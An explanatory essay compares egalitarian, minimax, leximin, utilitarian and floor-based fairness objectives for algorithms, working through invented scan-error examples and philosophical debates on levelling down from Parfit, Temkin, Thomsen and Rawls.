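# Minimax and Egalitarian Fairness Objectives, and Whether Societies Want Equal Outcomes

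## Equal outcomes, the worst-off group and the total: what each objective asks for

Many policies and algorithms serve some groups of people worse than others. A bank's credit model may be wrong about younger applicants more often than older ones, and a vaccination campaign may reach towns better than villages. Whoever designs such a policy or algorithm has to decide how results should be spread across groups. An egalitarian objective is to give every group equal results. A minimax objective, also called maximin, or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. A utilitarian objective is to make the total benefit as large as possible, whoever receives it. Philosophers and economists developed most of these ideas, and machine-learning researchers have since turned them into formulas for training algorithms.

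The objectives conflict because one policy usually has to serve everybody. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, describe this problem in prediction, where tuning a shared model for one subpopulation often makes it less accurate for another. If each group could have its own best policy without making the others worse off, the choice of objective would matter little.

### Benefit, loss and group error

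A benefit is whatever good a person gets from a decision. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this utility in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, and it is negative when the decision does harm. They count only what the decision adds or takes away, not how well the person's life is going otherwise. In this sense, the "worst-off" group is the one the policy serves worst, so a prosperous group could be worst-off if a speech recogniser makes more errors on its accent. Political philosophers more often use the term for the people who have least in life.

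A loss is a number saying how bad a result is. The simplest loss for an algorithm is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Group error is the average loss within one group, the quantity that Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use throughout:

L(g) = (sum of the losses of the members of g) ÷ (number of members of g).

With the 0-or-1 loss, L(g) is simply the share of the group's members who get a wrong decision.

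Suppose a health service can choose among five versions of an algorithm that reads screening scans. It serves three groups of equal size, A, B and C. The invented figures show the percentage of each group's scans that each version misreads.

| Errors for A, B and C (%) | Average error | Largest group error | Gap between largest and smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10, 30) | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| (7, 13, 27) | 15.7 | 27 | 20 |
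| (12, 18, 24) | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| (10, 20, 24) | 18 | 24 | 14 |
| (26, 26, 26) | 26 | 26 | 0 |

The same table can also be written as benefits. Let a group's benefit U(g) be the percentage of its scans that the software reads correctly, so that U(g) = 100 − L(g), and (12, 18, 24) becomes (88, 82, 76). The group with the largest error has the smallest benefit, so minimizing the largest error (minimax) and maximizing the smallest benefit (maximin) lead to the same choice. Han and colleagues also convert losses to benefits, by setting each group's utility equal to minus its expected loss.

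The translation depends on benefit and loss measuring the same thing. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies scarce goods such as specialist appointments, and defines a group's benefit as the share of its members who both need the good and get it. A group with few sick members scores low on that measure even if the algorithm makes few mistakes about it. So the group with the smallest benefit may not be the group with the largest error.

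### The objectives and their formulas

Utilitarians rank options by the sum of everyone's benefit. For a population of fixed size, ranking by the average comes to the same thing. In losses, the designer minimises

s(A)·L(A) + s(B)·L(B) + s(C)·L(C),

where s(g) is the group's share of the population. Here each share is one third, and the lowest average, 15, belongs to (5, 10, 30). d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, restate the rule as a comparison of gains and losses: a change is at least as good as staying put when the gainers gain at least as much as the losers lose. Going from (12, 18, 24) to (5, 10, 30), A gains 7 points and B gains 8 while C loses 6, so the change passes.

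The sum does not depend on who gains. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a world where half the people have a benefit of 1 and the other half have 0, which ranks equal to a world where everybody has 0.5. The size of a group matters a great deal, though. If C made up only 2 per cent of the population, its error of 30 would add 0.6 points to the average.

A parity constraint requires some result to be the same in every group:

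L(A) = L(B) = L(C).

Only (26, 26, 26) meets this constraint. Designers can loosen it by allowing a tolerance t, so that the largest group error may exceed the smallest by at most t. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests, for example, that an algorithm's predicted rates of reoffending should not differ by more than 5 per cent between racial groups. In the scan example, a tolerance of 5 points still admits only (26, 26, 26). A tolerance of 12 points also admits (12, 18, 24), which has a lower average error. Parity alone cannot rank the options that satisfy it, since (60, 60, 60) is as equal as (26, 26, 26). Designers therefore combine it with something to optimise, typically the average.

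Overall error is only one of the things a designer can equalise. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, set out three common alternatives for yes-or-no decisions:

- Demographic parity equalises the rate of favourable decisions: P(favourable | group) is the same for every group.
- Equal opportunity equalises that rate among people whose true outcome is the favourable one, such as borrowers who would repay: P(favourable | would repay, group) is the same for every group.
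- Equalized odds adds a matching condition for people whose true outcome is unfavourable: P(favourable | would not repay, group) must be the same too.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, point out that the standard group fairness measures in machine learning all compare group averages and require parity between them.

Under minimax the designer looks at one number per option, the largest group error, and minimises it:

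minimise max{L(A), L(B), L(C)}, or in benefits, maximise min{U(A), U(B), U(C)}.

Two versions tie at 24. Only the largest error counts, so a sixth version with errors of (23.9, 23.9, 23.9) would beat both of them, even though it nearly doubles A's error from 12. Rawls's difference principle has the same structure. It requires social and economic inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, but it concerns what he called primary goods, such as income, rather than utility.

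Ties like the one at 24 become a problem when there are three or more groups. With two groups, a tie on the worse result leaves one other error to compare, and the lower one is better. With three, someone has to choose between A's interest and B's. Diana and colleagues at first broke such ties by choosing the lowest average error, but that doesn't help here because both versions average 18.

Leximin breaks ties in the worst-off group's error by comparing the next-worst groups. It sorts the group errors of each option from largest to smallest, L₁ ≥ L₂ ≥ L₃, and keeps the options with the smallest L₁. Among those, it keeps the ones with the smallest L₂, and then the ones with the smallest L₃. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) defines the rule for group errors by this recursion. In the example, the smallest L₁ is 24, which leaves two versions. The smallest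 L₂ among them is 18, which leaves (12, 18, 24). Leximin compares groups by rank, so the second-worst group under one option may be a different group from the second-worst under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives an example with benefits instead of errors: maximin is indifferent between (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6), while leximin ranks them in that order from worst to best.

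A floor constraint guarantees everyone a minimum benefit and maximises the average or total above it. In losses the floor becomes a cap c on every group's error:

minimise the average error, subject to L(g) ≤ c for every group g.

A cap of 27 rules out (5, 10, 30), and of the remaining four versions, (7, 13, 27) has the lowest average, at 15.7. Diana and colleagues adjust the cap to trade accuracy against protection of the worst-off. At 30 or above, the cap has no effect and the designer gets the lowest-average version; at 24, only the two minimax versions meet it; below 24, none does. Philosophers' sufficiency view can be looser than this. Baumann and colleagues formulate it as requiring only a minimum, with no further rule above it, so at a cap of 27 four of the five versions would pass, including the equal one. The priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient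 is, also lies between the total and maximin, but it uses weights instead of a threshold.

Pareto dominance, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a way of comparing two options without trading one group's interest against another's. An option with errors L(g) dominates an option with errors L′(g) if

L(g) ≤ L′(g) for every group g, and L(g) < L′(g) for at least one.

Both minimax versions dominate (26, 26, 26), since all their group errors are below 26. The lowest-average and capped versions do not, because C's error is higher under them, at 30 and 27. None of the first four versions in the table dominates another. Plain minimax can tie a dominated option with the one that dominates it, as with (13, 18, 24) and (12, 18, 24). Leximin breaks such ties because it keeps comparing group errors until it finds a difference.

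### Equalising and helping the worst-off

Starting from (5, 10, 30), equalising and minimax both raise the errors of A and B and lower C's, to 26 under equalising and 24 under minimax. The two objectives diverge when the starting point is (12, 18, 24). Moving from there to (26, 26, 26) closes the 12-point gap but makes every group worse off, including C. Even if the service could deliberately add errors for A and B until all three groups stood at 24, C would gain nothing from closing the gap. Diana and colleagues show more generally that a minimax model never has a higher error for any group than a model that equalises errors. d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same distinction, noting that a more extreme egalitarian principle could justify cutting one person's utility just to narrow the differences, with no gain to anyone else, which neither maximin nor leximin ever calls for.

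Still, maximin and equality often lead to the same outcome, and Bachmat and Livni Navon work out when. Their conditions are, roughly, that the good is scarce, every group could use more of it, and the designer can move it freely between groups. If one group is then ahead of the rest, the designer can raise the minimum by taking a little from that group and giving it to the group at the bottom. The minimum stops rising only when all the groups are level, so maximin produces equality as a by-product. Accuracy on scans can't be moved between groups in this way. If the software misreads C's scans because the images are poor, making it less accurate for A does not make it more accurate for C.

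Even when maximin produces equality, it equalizes the benefit the designer chose to measure. For example, a clinic might be able to reach 100 sick people across two groups of the same size, one with 200 sick people and the other with 100. Bachmat and Livni Navon's maximin rule divides the number of sick people reached in each group by the group's size, so the clinic would reach 50 people in each. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to reach the same fraction of the sick in each group, which means about 67 people in the first and 33 in the second. The two rules agree when the groups have equal rates of sickness.

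This overlap makes evidence about what people want harder to interpret. Someone who prefers (26, 26, 26) to (5, 10, 30) may care about the gap or about C, and we can't tell which from that choice alone. We can separate the two motives only by also offering an option like (12, 18, 24).

### Groups and individuals

A group's error rate is an average, so its members can face very different risks. In version (12, 18, 24), group A has the lowest error, at 12 per cent. That average could come from nine-tenths of its members facing a 5 per cent chance of a misread scan and one-tenth facing a 75 per cent chance. The worst-served people in the population would then be in group A, but a designer applying minimax to groups would focus on reducing error in group C, which has the highest average.

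Dividing people into finer groups has limited benefits. Suppose there are equal numbers of older women, younger women, older men and younger men, and an algorithm makes errors on 40 per cent of the older women and younger men but on none of the others. Women, men, the old and the young each have an error rate of 20 per cent, so an audit by sex and then by age would find perfect parity. Dentcheva and Tian also retell an older objection to demographic parity, that a decision-maker can meet it by selecting the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of another. The selection rates match, but equally qualified people get opposite decisions.

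Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, showed how to separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. They gave each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved refusal, then applied an inequality index from economics to these benefits. The index splits exactly into a between-group part, calculated as if each person received their group's average benefit, and a within-group part. For one algorithm in their ten-person illustration, the index is 0.2 and the between-group part is only 0.025. In their experiments with the fairness methods of the time, removing the between-group part could increase the within-group part, sometimes enough to make overall inequality higher than under ordinary training.

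*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of recommender systems, had four language models recommend films, jobs and music. It measured inequality in the quality of the recommendations with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well and approaches 1 when a few people get nearly everything. For films, the best-performing model scored 0.13 across twelve groups defined by sex, age and occupation, and 0.705 across individual users. Luck probably explains some of that difference. Only about 38 per cent of users got even one suitable film among their ten recommendations, so much of the individual inequality is between users who happened to get one and users who did not. The job recommendations were also very unequal between groups, so group figures do not always show low inequality.

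Applying maximin directly to individuals can let one person determine the result. With a 0-or-1 loss, almost any version of the scan software misreads somebody, so the worst-off individual has a loss of 1 under all of these versions and maximin cannot rank them. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes the same sensitivity in benefits, where one person at zero makes the minimum zero whatever happens to everyone else. Averaging over a group avoids this problem but hides differences within the group.

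## The case for equal outcomes, and the objection that it can make everyone worse off

Neither the average outcome nor the minimum measures how far apart people are. Egalitarians think the gap itself can be a reason for complaint. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and their answers affect whether they have any reason to close a gap when doing so would help nobody.

### Why egalitarians object to inequality

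One argument for equality makes equal shares the default, so that inequality has to be justified. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, start from the idea that all people have the same moral worth, so nobody may impose a distribution on others who have good reason to reject it. Someone who wants a larger share must give the others a reason they could accept, and can't ask them to give more than he or she would. If nobody can produce such a reason, equal shares are the only legitimate ones. Some inequality can still be justified. People with expensive illnesses, for example, could give a reason for extra money that most others would accept.

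Another argument for equality is that much inequality comes from luck. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, develops it from remarks by Rawls. If food fell from the sky and more of it landed near some people than others, the lucky ones could hardly say they had earned the difference. Farmers who work equally hard and well on soil of different quality also end up unequal through luck, as do people who put the same effort into different inborn talents. Some egalitarians also count the capacity for effort as an inborn talent. Most, however, see nothing to correct if someone is poorer only because she chose to work less.

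Parfit warns that this argument may show only that people have no claim to keep advantages they got by luck. A utilitarian can agree with that and still give the surplus to whoever would benefit most, so the argument needs a further premise to show that everyone should have the same.

Telic egalitarians think it "in itself bad if some people are worse off than others", apart from effects such as envy, conflict or loss of self-respect. Parfit took the name from the Greek word for an end or goal. To isolate the belief, he imagines a world whose two halves know nothing of each other, perhaps because no one has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half the people are at 100, on some scale of how well their lives go, and half are at 200. If everyone were at 140 instead, the average would fall from 150 to 140. The inequality can't cause envy or servility between people who have never heard of each other,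 so someone who still prefers 140 for all because it is equal must think that inequality is bad whatever it leads to.

Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. This unfairness depends on how people fare relative to one another, so it can get worse even while everyone prospers. Temkin compares a society where some people are at 20 and others at 10 with one where some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. The second is a much better place to live, but he thinks it is also more unequal because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000.

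Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think we should sometimes aim for equality, not because inequality makes the world worse but for another moral reason, such as a right to equal shares. They object to inequality when it involves wrongdoing. Suppose a group of people are about to divide some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unequally among them. A telic egalitarian has a reason to even out the shares, but a deontic egalitarian may not, since nobody has done wrong. Some deontic views apply only within a community or among people who have produced something together, so they don't cover the gap between rich and poor countries. Parfit points out that such a view could require less global redistribution than utilitarianism does.

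Relational egalitarians care most about how people stand towards each other. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017), an introduction to political philosophy for computer scientists, takes this view from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that inequalities in income or welfare may be acceptable so long as citizens have equal political and democratic status. Kuppler and colleagues specify that everyone needs enough to take part in society as an equal, free from coercion and domination. Anderson developed the view partly in opposition to egalitarians who would correct inequalities caused by bad luck but not those caused by choice. If a woman chooses to give up paid work to look after a disabled parent, those egalitarians would say she is owed nothing. Anderson objects that this would leave the woman vulnerable, however freely she chose.

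### Why parity appeals in algorithmic decisions

These theories are about whole lives or whole societies, whereas a parity constraint applies to one decision rule. Binns connects the two by asking what could be wrong with an algorithm that treats groups differently. Many philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's mental state, such as contempt or animosity, but software has no such states. Others say discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, but every statistical prediction generalises from some people to others, as does a job test. Binns concludes that egalitarian norms better explain what could be wrong with such an algorithm, and that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for a variety of these norms.

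A gap between groups can be a sign that something has gone wrong, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a cancer is equally common among men and women, but diagnostic software reports it in 20 per cent of the men it scans and 10 per cent of the women. It must be misdiagnosing people in at least one group. This can happen even if the software doesn't use anyone's sex. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* gives the example of an algorithm that uses height, which will affect men and women differently because height and sex are correlated. The paper also describes how biased records can cause a gap. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they record more crime there, and an algorithm trained on those records will overestimate how likely the residents are to commit crimes.

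Parity also addresses complaints about how one group is treated compared with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some writers take fairness to be comparative, so they judge an algorithm by how it assesses one person or group relative to another. A creditworthy woman whom a bank refuses has a complaint however the bank treats anyone else. If the bank wrongly refuses women twice as often as men, she has a second complaint, about the difference. Only the second would disappear if the bank began refusing creditworthy men just as often. Parfit points out that if we treated everyone equally unjustly, there would be no comparative injustice, but the treatment would still be unjust.

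Parity is also easier to check than minimax fairness. To measure a gap in approval rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and a record of who belongs to which group. For a gap in error rates, she also needs the true outcomes. To check that a model is minimax, she has to know how well every other available model would have served the worst-off group. A regulator who wants a test that outsiders can repeat therefore has good reason to favor parity.

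How much equality is appropriate also depends on the kind of decision. Binns borrows the idea of "spheres of justice" from the political theorist Michael Walzer. We expect everyone to have a vote regardless of talent, and would object to a test for voters even if anybody could take it, but few people object to tests for jobs. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may therefore suit hiring and insurance, while airport security may call for searching every group at the same rate, even if the groups differ in risk, because singling out one group weakens people's sense of solidarity.

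The same gap can arise innocently in one setting and through wrongdoing in another, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Binns discusses COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Recorded reoffending rates differ between black and white defendants, which makes it mathematically impossible to equalise some measures of accuracy and error at the same time. A deontic egalitarian would ask how the rates came to differ and who was responsible. Binns accepts that the answer wouldn't be enough to choose a fairness measure.

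### The levelling-down objection

Kuppler and colleagues state the objection with two people and two options. Under (1, 10), the first person has 1 unit of some good and the second has 10. Under (1, 1), both have 1, so (1, 10) Pareto-dominates it. Against a telic egalitarian the argument goes as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in at least one respect, however it comes about.
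2. Going from (1, 10) to (1, 1) removes the inequality.
3. So going from (1, 10) to (1, 1) makes things better in at least one respect.
4. But the first person gains nothing and the second loses 9, and a change can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
5. So the change is not better in any respect, and inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit, who named the objection, illustrated it with blindness. If it is bad that some people can see and others cannot, then it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if this helped no one else. Many people find this impossible to believe. An egalitarian could reply that only inequality in resources is bad. But she would then have to accept that a natural disaster would be in one way good if it destroyed only the extra resources of the better-off, which Parfit thinks is almost as implausible.

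The most common reply is that equality is one value among several. Parfit calls people who hold this view pluralist egalitarians. In his example, someone who cared only about equality would choose a world where everyone is at 150 over one where half are at 199 and half at 200, but most pluralists would choose the second world because it is far better for everyone and only slightly unequal. They would also prefer everyone at 150 to a world with half at 101 and half at 200, even though the second world's average is half a point higher. By the same reasoning, a pluralist can choose (1, 10) over (1, 1), and can be as horrified as anyone at the idea of blinding people.

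This reply defeats the objection as Kuppler and colleagues put it, that egalitarians must recommend levelling down, but it does not answer step 4. Parfit insists that the objector sees nothing good at all about blinding the sighted, whereas a pluralist has to say there is something good about it that other considerations outweigh. Pluralism is also hard to apply. Suppose half the population is at 200 and the other half is somewhere below 150. A pluralist has to decide how low the worse-off half must be before it would be better for everyone to be at 150. Parfit finds this hard to answer for figures from about 120 to 150 and knows of no principle that would settle it, but a pluralist who designs an algorithm will still have to choose a number.

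Step 4 itself is open to attack. Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from a premise he calls the Slogan: a situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone. He offers two counterexamples. In the first, which he adapts from Parfit, a generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The children born later would be different people. Those born now would have poorer lives than the later children would, but they can't complain about the policy, because without it they wouldn't exist. So using up the resources is worse for nobody, and the parents enjoy themselves more. Most people still think it is the worse policy.

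A defender of the Slogan could answer that it was only meant for cases in which the same people exist either way. The second counterexample meets that condition by comparing two afterlives with the same saints and sinners. In one, people fare as they deserve. In the other, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners do better than the saints. Many people would say that something is wrong with this other afterlife. If they are right, desert matters even when it benefits no one, and fairness might too.

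Temkin's examples show that the Slogan is not self-evident, but not that equality is one of the exceptions to it. Someone could agree about the saints and sinners, give up the Slogan, and still be certain that there is nothing good about blinding people. Temkin accepts that the all-blind world is better in one respect, because it is fairer, but terrible overall. The telic view is therefore coherent, but its holders have to accept a judgement that many people reject outright.

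Deontic egalitarians can avoid that judgement. They don't claim that inequality makes an outcome worse, so they needn't think that removing it makes the outcome better. Parfit suggests a version of the view in which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim to have the others brought down. This version escapes the objection, but only because of the added restriction. A deontic egalitarian who believed in a plain right to equal treatment might still tell an official to give both people 1. Avoiding the judgement also leaves deontic egalitarians with no objection to the world of two unconnected halves, and makes it harder for them to explain why anyone should make up for disadvantages that nature has caused.

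The objection is harder to apply to the relational view. Suppose a town council runs a swimming pool that only one ethnic group may use, a court orders it to admit everyone, and the council closes the pool instead. If only access to swimming counts, this is levelling down, since the excluded residents could not use the pool before and still cannot. But they may have gained something, because there is no longer a sign at the gate that marks them as inferior. Or they may have learned that the council would rather have no pool than let them in, which leaves them no closer to equal standing. A relational egalitarian can approve of the closure in the first case and condemn it in the second. If people's standing improves, somebody has benefited, so the change was not really levelling down. If a gap involves no insult and makes no one dependent on anyone else, relational egalitarians do not object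 to it. This answers the objection well, but it defends equality of standing and gives little support to equal outcomes as such.

### How parity constraints level down

In machine learning, levelling down can happen without anyone recommending it, because a parity constraint can be met by making results worse for the better-off group. Suppose that scan software detects 90 per cent of the cancers in group A and 80 per cent in group C, where the images are poorer (the figures are invented). The developer has to equalise the two rates. She could collect better images from C, which takes money and time. She could also have the software discard, at random, one in nine of its positive results for group A. Detection in A would then fall to 80 per cent, and a report that gave only the gap between the groups would show complete success. But out of every 1,000 people in A who have cancer, 100 more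 would go home without a diagnosis. A few healthy people in A would avoid a false alarm, and nobody in C would benefit.

The developer also does not have to discard results deliberately. If she trains the software with a penalty on the gap, the training procedure searches for settings that reduce the combined error and penalty, and a loss for A lowers the penalty as much as an equal gain for C.

Equalising decision rates across groups can do similar damage when the groups really differ. Binns gives the example of software that predicts reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, a rule giving both sexes the same share of high-risk scores could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

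In 2023 Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell examined levelling down in fair machine learning, drawing on philosophical theories of distributive justice and the case law on equality. They found that researchers in the field do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down, though they did not conclude that it is always wrong. Justifying it would presumably require stating who lost, how much, and what the loss achieved, and a single figure for the gap does not include this information. Mittelstadt and his colleagues want the field to stop assuming strict equality by default and to think in terms of harms.

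They propose to "level up" with minimum rate constraints. These work like the floor constraints described earlier, but the floor applies to a rate, such as the share of cancers that the software detects in each group. If the minimum acceptable rate, m, is 85 per cent, group A passes at 90 and group C fails at 80. Making the software worse for A no longer helps satisfy the constraint, so the developer has to raise C's rate.

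Her efforts to help C may still harm some people in it. The cheapest way to detect more cancers is to have the software raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which sends more healthy people in C for biopsies. Setting a minimum for one rate can therefore make another worse unless the developer limits both or pays for better images. Somebody also has to choose m. At 75 per cent, both groups would pass and the 10-point gap between them would remain, while at 95 per cent there might be no model that complied. Still, choosing m means deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable, and doctors and patients can debate that more easily than the size of a gap.

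### Whether parity or harm explains what is wrong

The philosopher Sune Holm defends classification parity, the family of criteria that require equal error rates or something similar. He agrees that the usual criticism of it is a levelling-down objection, since parity can favour an algorithm that makes some groups worse off and none better off. But he reads classification parity as a deontic egalitarian view about how to distribute classifications among groups. On that reading, its supporters can use the deontic reply, because they need not believe that equal error rates make the world better in any way.

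Holm's reading may defend the supporters of parity better than it defends the constraint. The deontic reply works if the reason to close a gap applies only when closing it benefits the people who are worse off. The formula L(A) = L(C) contains no such condition, and software that has to satisfy it will do so even at a loss to A. A developer who accepted the reply would have to add the condition, for instance by forbidding any increase in one group's error that doesn't reduce the error of a group that is doing worse. The result would no longer be a simple parity constraint.

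Holm also argues that parity criteria apply a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that in this context Broome's principle would require equal chances for actual individuals, such as an equal chance of an accurate prediction. Equal averages across groups don't guarantee equal chances for the individuals in them.

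Thomsen rejects parity more completely, arguing that there is no moral reason to pursue it for its own sake. He tests three versions of it on the case of a hospital that uses software to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Untreated malignant tumours are usually fatal, and treatment has severe side effects.

He begins with equal rates of diagnosis. Tumours are malignant in 50 per cent of majority patients and 20 per cent of minority patients, so software that never made a mistake would diagnose cancer at unequal rates. The hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people. Next he supposes that the software is right about 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients, and that the lower figure cannot be raised. Equal accuracy would then mean misdiagnosing another 4 in every 100 majority patients, to no one's benefit.

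The last version concerns how wrong diagnoses split between false alarms and missed cancers. Thomsen assumes that a missed cancer kills a majority patient but only makes a minority patient more ill. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes tend to be false alarms for the majority and missed cancers for the minority. The hospital could equalise the split by missing more cancers among majority patients, but more of them would then die and no minority patient would be better off.

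Thomsen thinks even a telic egalitarian like Temkin is unlikely to see any good in these changes. Telic egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and an error rate is a poor guide to that. A parity constraint also applies regardless of which group is worse off overall. If the software worked better for a group that was otherwise poorer and sicker, making it worse for them would satisfy the constraint but increase inequality between lives.

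Thomsen himself argues that an algorithm's unequal effects on groups are bad when, and because, they cause harm. Which mistakes cause harm depends on the decision. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for the patient, but a prisoner applying for parole gains if the software wrongly rates him a low risk. Thomsen thinks this explains why people care most about equal accuracy in medicine and about the kind of error in criminal justice.

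Whether anyone could have avoided the mistakes also matters. The software is right 99 per cent of the time for majority patients and 95 per cent for minority patients. If developers could raise the lower figure without making the majority worse off, the extra mistakes are a harm. If no one could raise it, then according to Thomsen the minority patients are unlucky, but the unequal treatment has not harmed them in this way.

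A lot depends on what counts as unavoidable. Thomsen mentions limits in the available data as a possible cause. Suppose the hospital has few scans of minority patients because for decades it discouraged them from coming. A developer who started work this year could not have avoided the mistakes, but the hospital could have. Binns quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's remark that statistical facts "are often facts about how we choose to act", and concludes that anyone assessing a disparity has to look into its history. An account based on harm can do so by counting what the hospital did earlier. It then needs a view of what the hospital owed those patients, which is the kind of question deontic egalitarians ask.

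Thomsen raises another problem, which concerns scarcity. Suppose a university has 100 places and uses software to rank several hundred applicants. The same number of people will be refused whatever the ranking, so it is hard to see what extra harm is done if most of them are minority applicants. Thomsen answers that the same refusal harms some people more than others, and that members of groups with a history of discrimination often have less to fall back on. Moving some refusals to people who can bear them better reduces the total harm, even though the number of refusals stays the same.

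Thomsen adds that unequal treatment can also do harm when people learn about it. In his example, a hospital diagnoses majority patients with software and minority patients by tossing a coin. Besides the wrong diagnoses, minority patients will feel humiliated, and some people will take the practice as evidence that the groups differ in worth. The stigma and loss of trust also affect members of the minority who were never patients there. Relational egalitarians object to something similar, though Thomsen counts it as one harm among others.

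Thomsen therefore gives equality a limited role. Where more equal treatment would reduce stigma, developers have a reason to provide it, until the loss of accuracy does more harm than the stigma they prevent. They would have to estimate how badly each kind of mistake affects each group, which is much harder than calculating a gap in error rates. He admits that many developers will lack the information and money to make these estimates well.

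## The case for putting the worst-off first

A rule based only on how the worst-off fare never calls for levelling down. Rawls (1999) gave the best-known argument for such a rule in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. The book defends the difference principle, the idea that inequalities should be judged by what they do for the least advantaged. Rawls offers several arguments for the principle, some stronger than others.

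### The original position

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles that will govern their society before they know who they will be in it. He calls this situation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The parties, as he calls these people, don't know their class, their talents or what they will value in life, but they do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each wants as large a share as possible of primary goods, the things that people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. The parties take no interest in how well the others do and don't envy anyone.

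Rawls does not think real people are this self-interested. Behind the veil, though, self-interest has much the same effect as benevolence, because a party who does not know whether she is a cleaner or a surgeon has to consider the interests of both and cannot argue for principles that favour her own profession. Rawls concludes that whatever principles the parties agree on would be fair. Experimenters have since tried to imitate the veil with real people, but Rawls's argument is about what it would be reasonable to choose.

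He argues that the parties would begin with equal shares, because none of them can reasonably expect more and none has a reason to accept less. But suppose that paying some people more would cover the cost of their training and make society more productive, leaving everyone with more. The parties feel no envy, so they have no reason to turn this down. Because they start from equality, whoever would gain least can veto any inequality that isn't good for her.

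This reasoning alone does not single out the difference principle. Suppose equal division gives two classes shares of primary goods of (10, 10), and two other sets of institutions would give them (14, 20) and (13, 60). Both alternatives make everyone better off than equal division does. The difference principle selects (14, 20), and Rawls needs further premises to explain why the parties would give up 40 units for the better-off class to save 1 for the worse-off class.

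### Choosing by the worst outcome

The maximin rule for choice under uncertainty tells a person to compare the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The rule selects C, which gains at least $500 whatever happens. It takes no account of probabilities. If circumstance 3 had a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, B would gain $1,255 on average and C only $775. Rawls agrees that the rule is usually a poor guide, but the economist Harsanyi (1975) attacked him for relying on it at all in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*.

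Rawls thinks the original position is an exception. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties have no reliable way to estimate how likely they are to end up in any given position.
2. They care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that the maximin rule secures for them.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. When all of this is true to a high degree, it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst outcome.
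5. Rawls's principles of justice have a better worst outcome than the principle of maximising average utility.
6. So the parties would choose Rawls's principles.

The veil makes the premise about probabilities true almost by definition. The parties don't know what kinds of society are possible, let alone how many people would be poor in each. Rawls argues that they would have no evidence for assuming an equal chance of being anyone, and that they must be able to justify so important a choice to their descendants. A critic can answer that Rawls chose to keep them so ignorant. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, lists the parties' knowledge of probabilities and their attitude to risk among several assumptions that affect which principle they choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, gives the parties equal chances and a cautious attitude, and arrives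 at a principle between Rawls's and the utilitarian one.

The premises about gains and losses depend heavily on liberty. Rawls points out that a utilitarian society might allow serious restrictions of liberty, or even slavery, if other people benefited enough. His own principles guarantee equal basic liberties before any question of income arises. He thinks it would be unwise for the parties to gamble that guarantee for a chance of greater wealth.

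Reasoning from the worst outcome strongly supports equal liberties but only weakly supports the difference principle. A rival society could also guarantee equal liberties and fair opportunity, ensure that nobody fell below a decent income, and then maximise average utility. Its poorest members might have less than they would under the difference principle, but their position would not be intolerable. Rawls later accepted that this reasoning gives the difference principle little support against such a rival.

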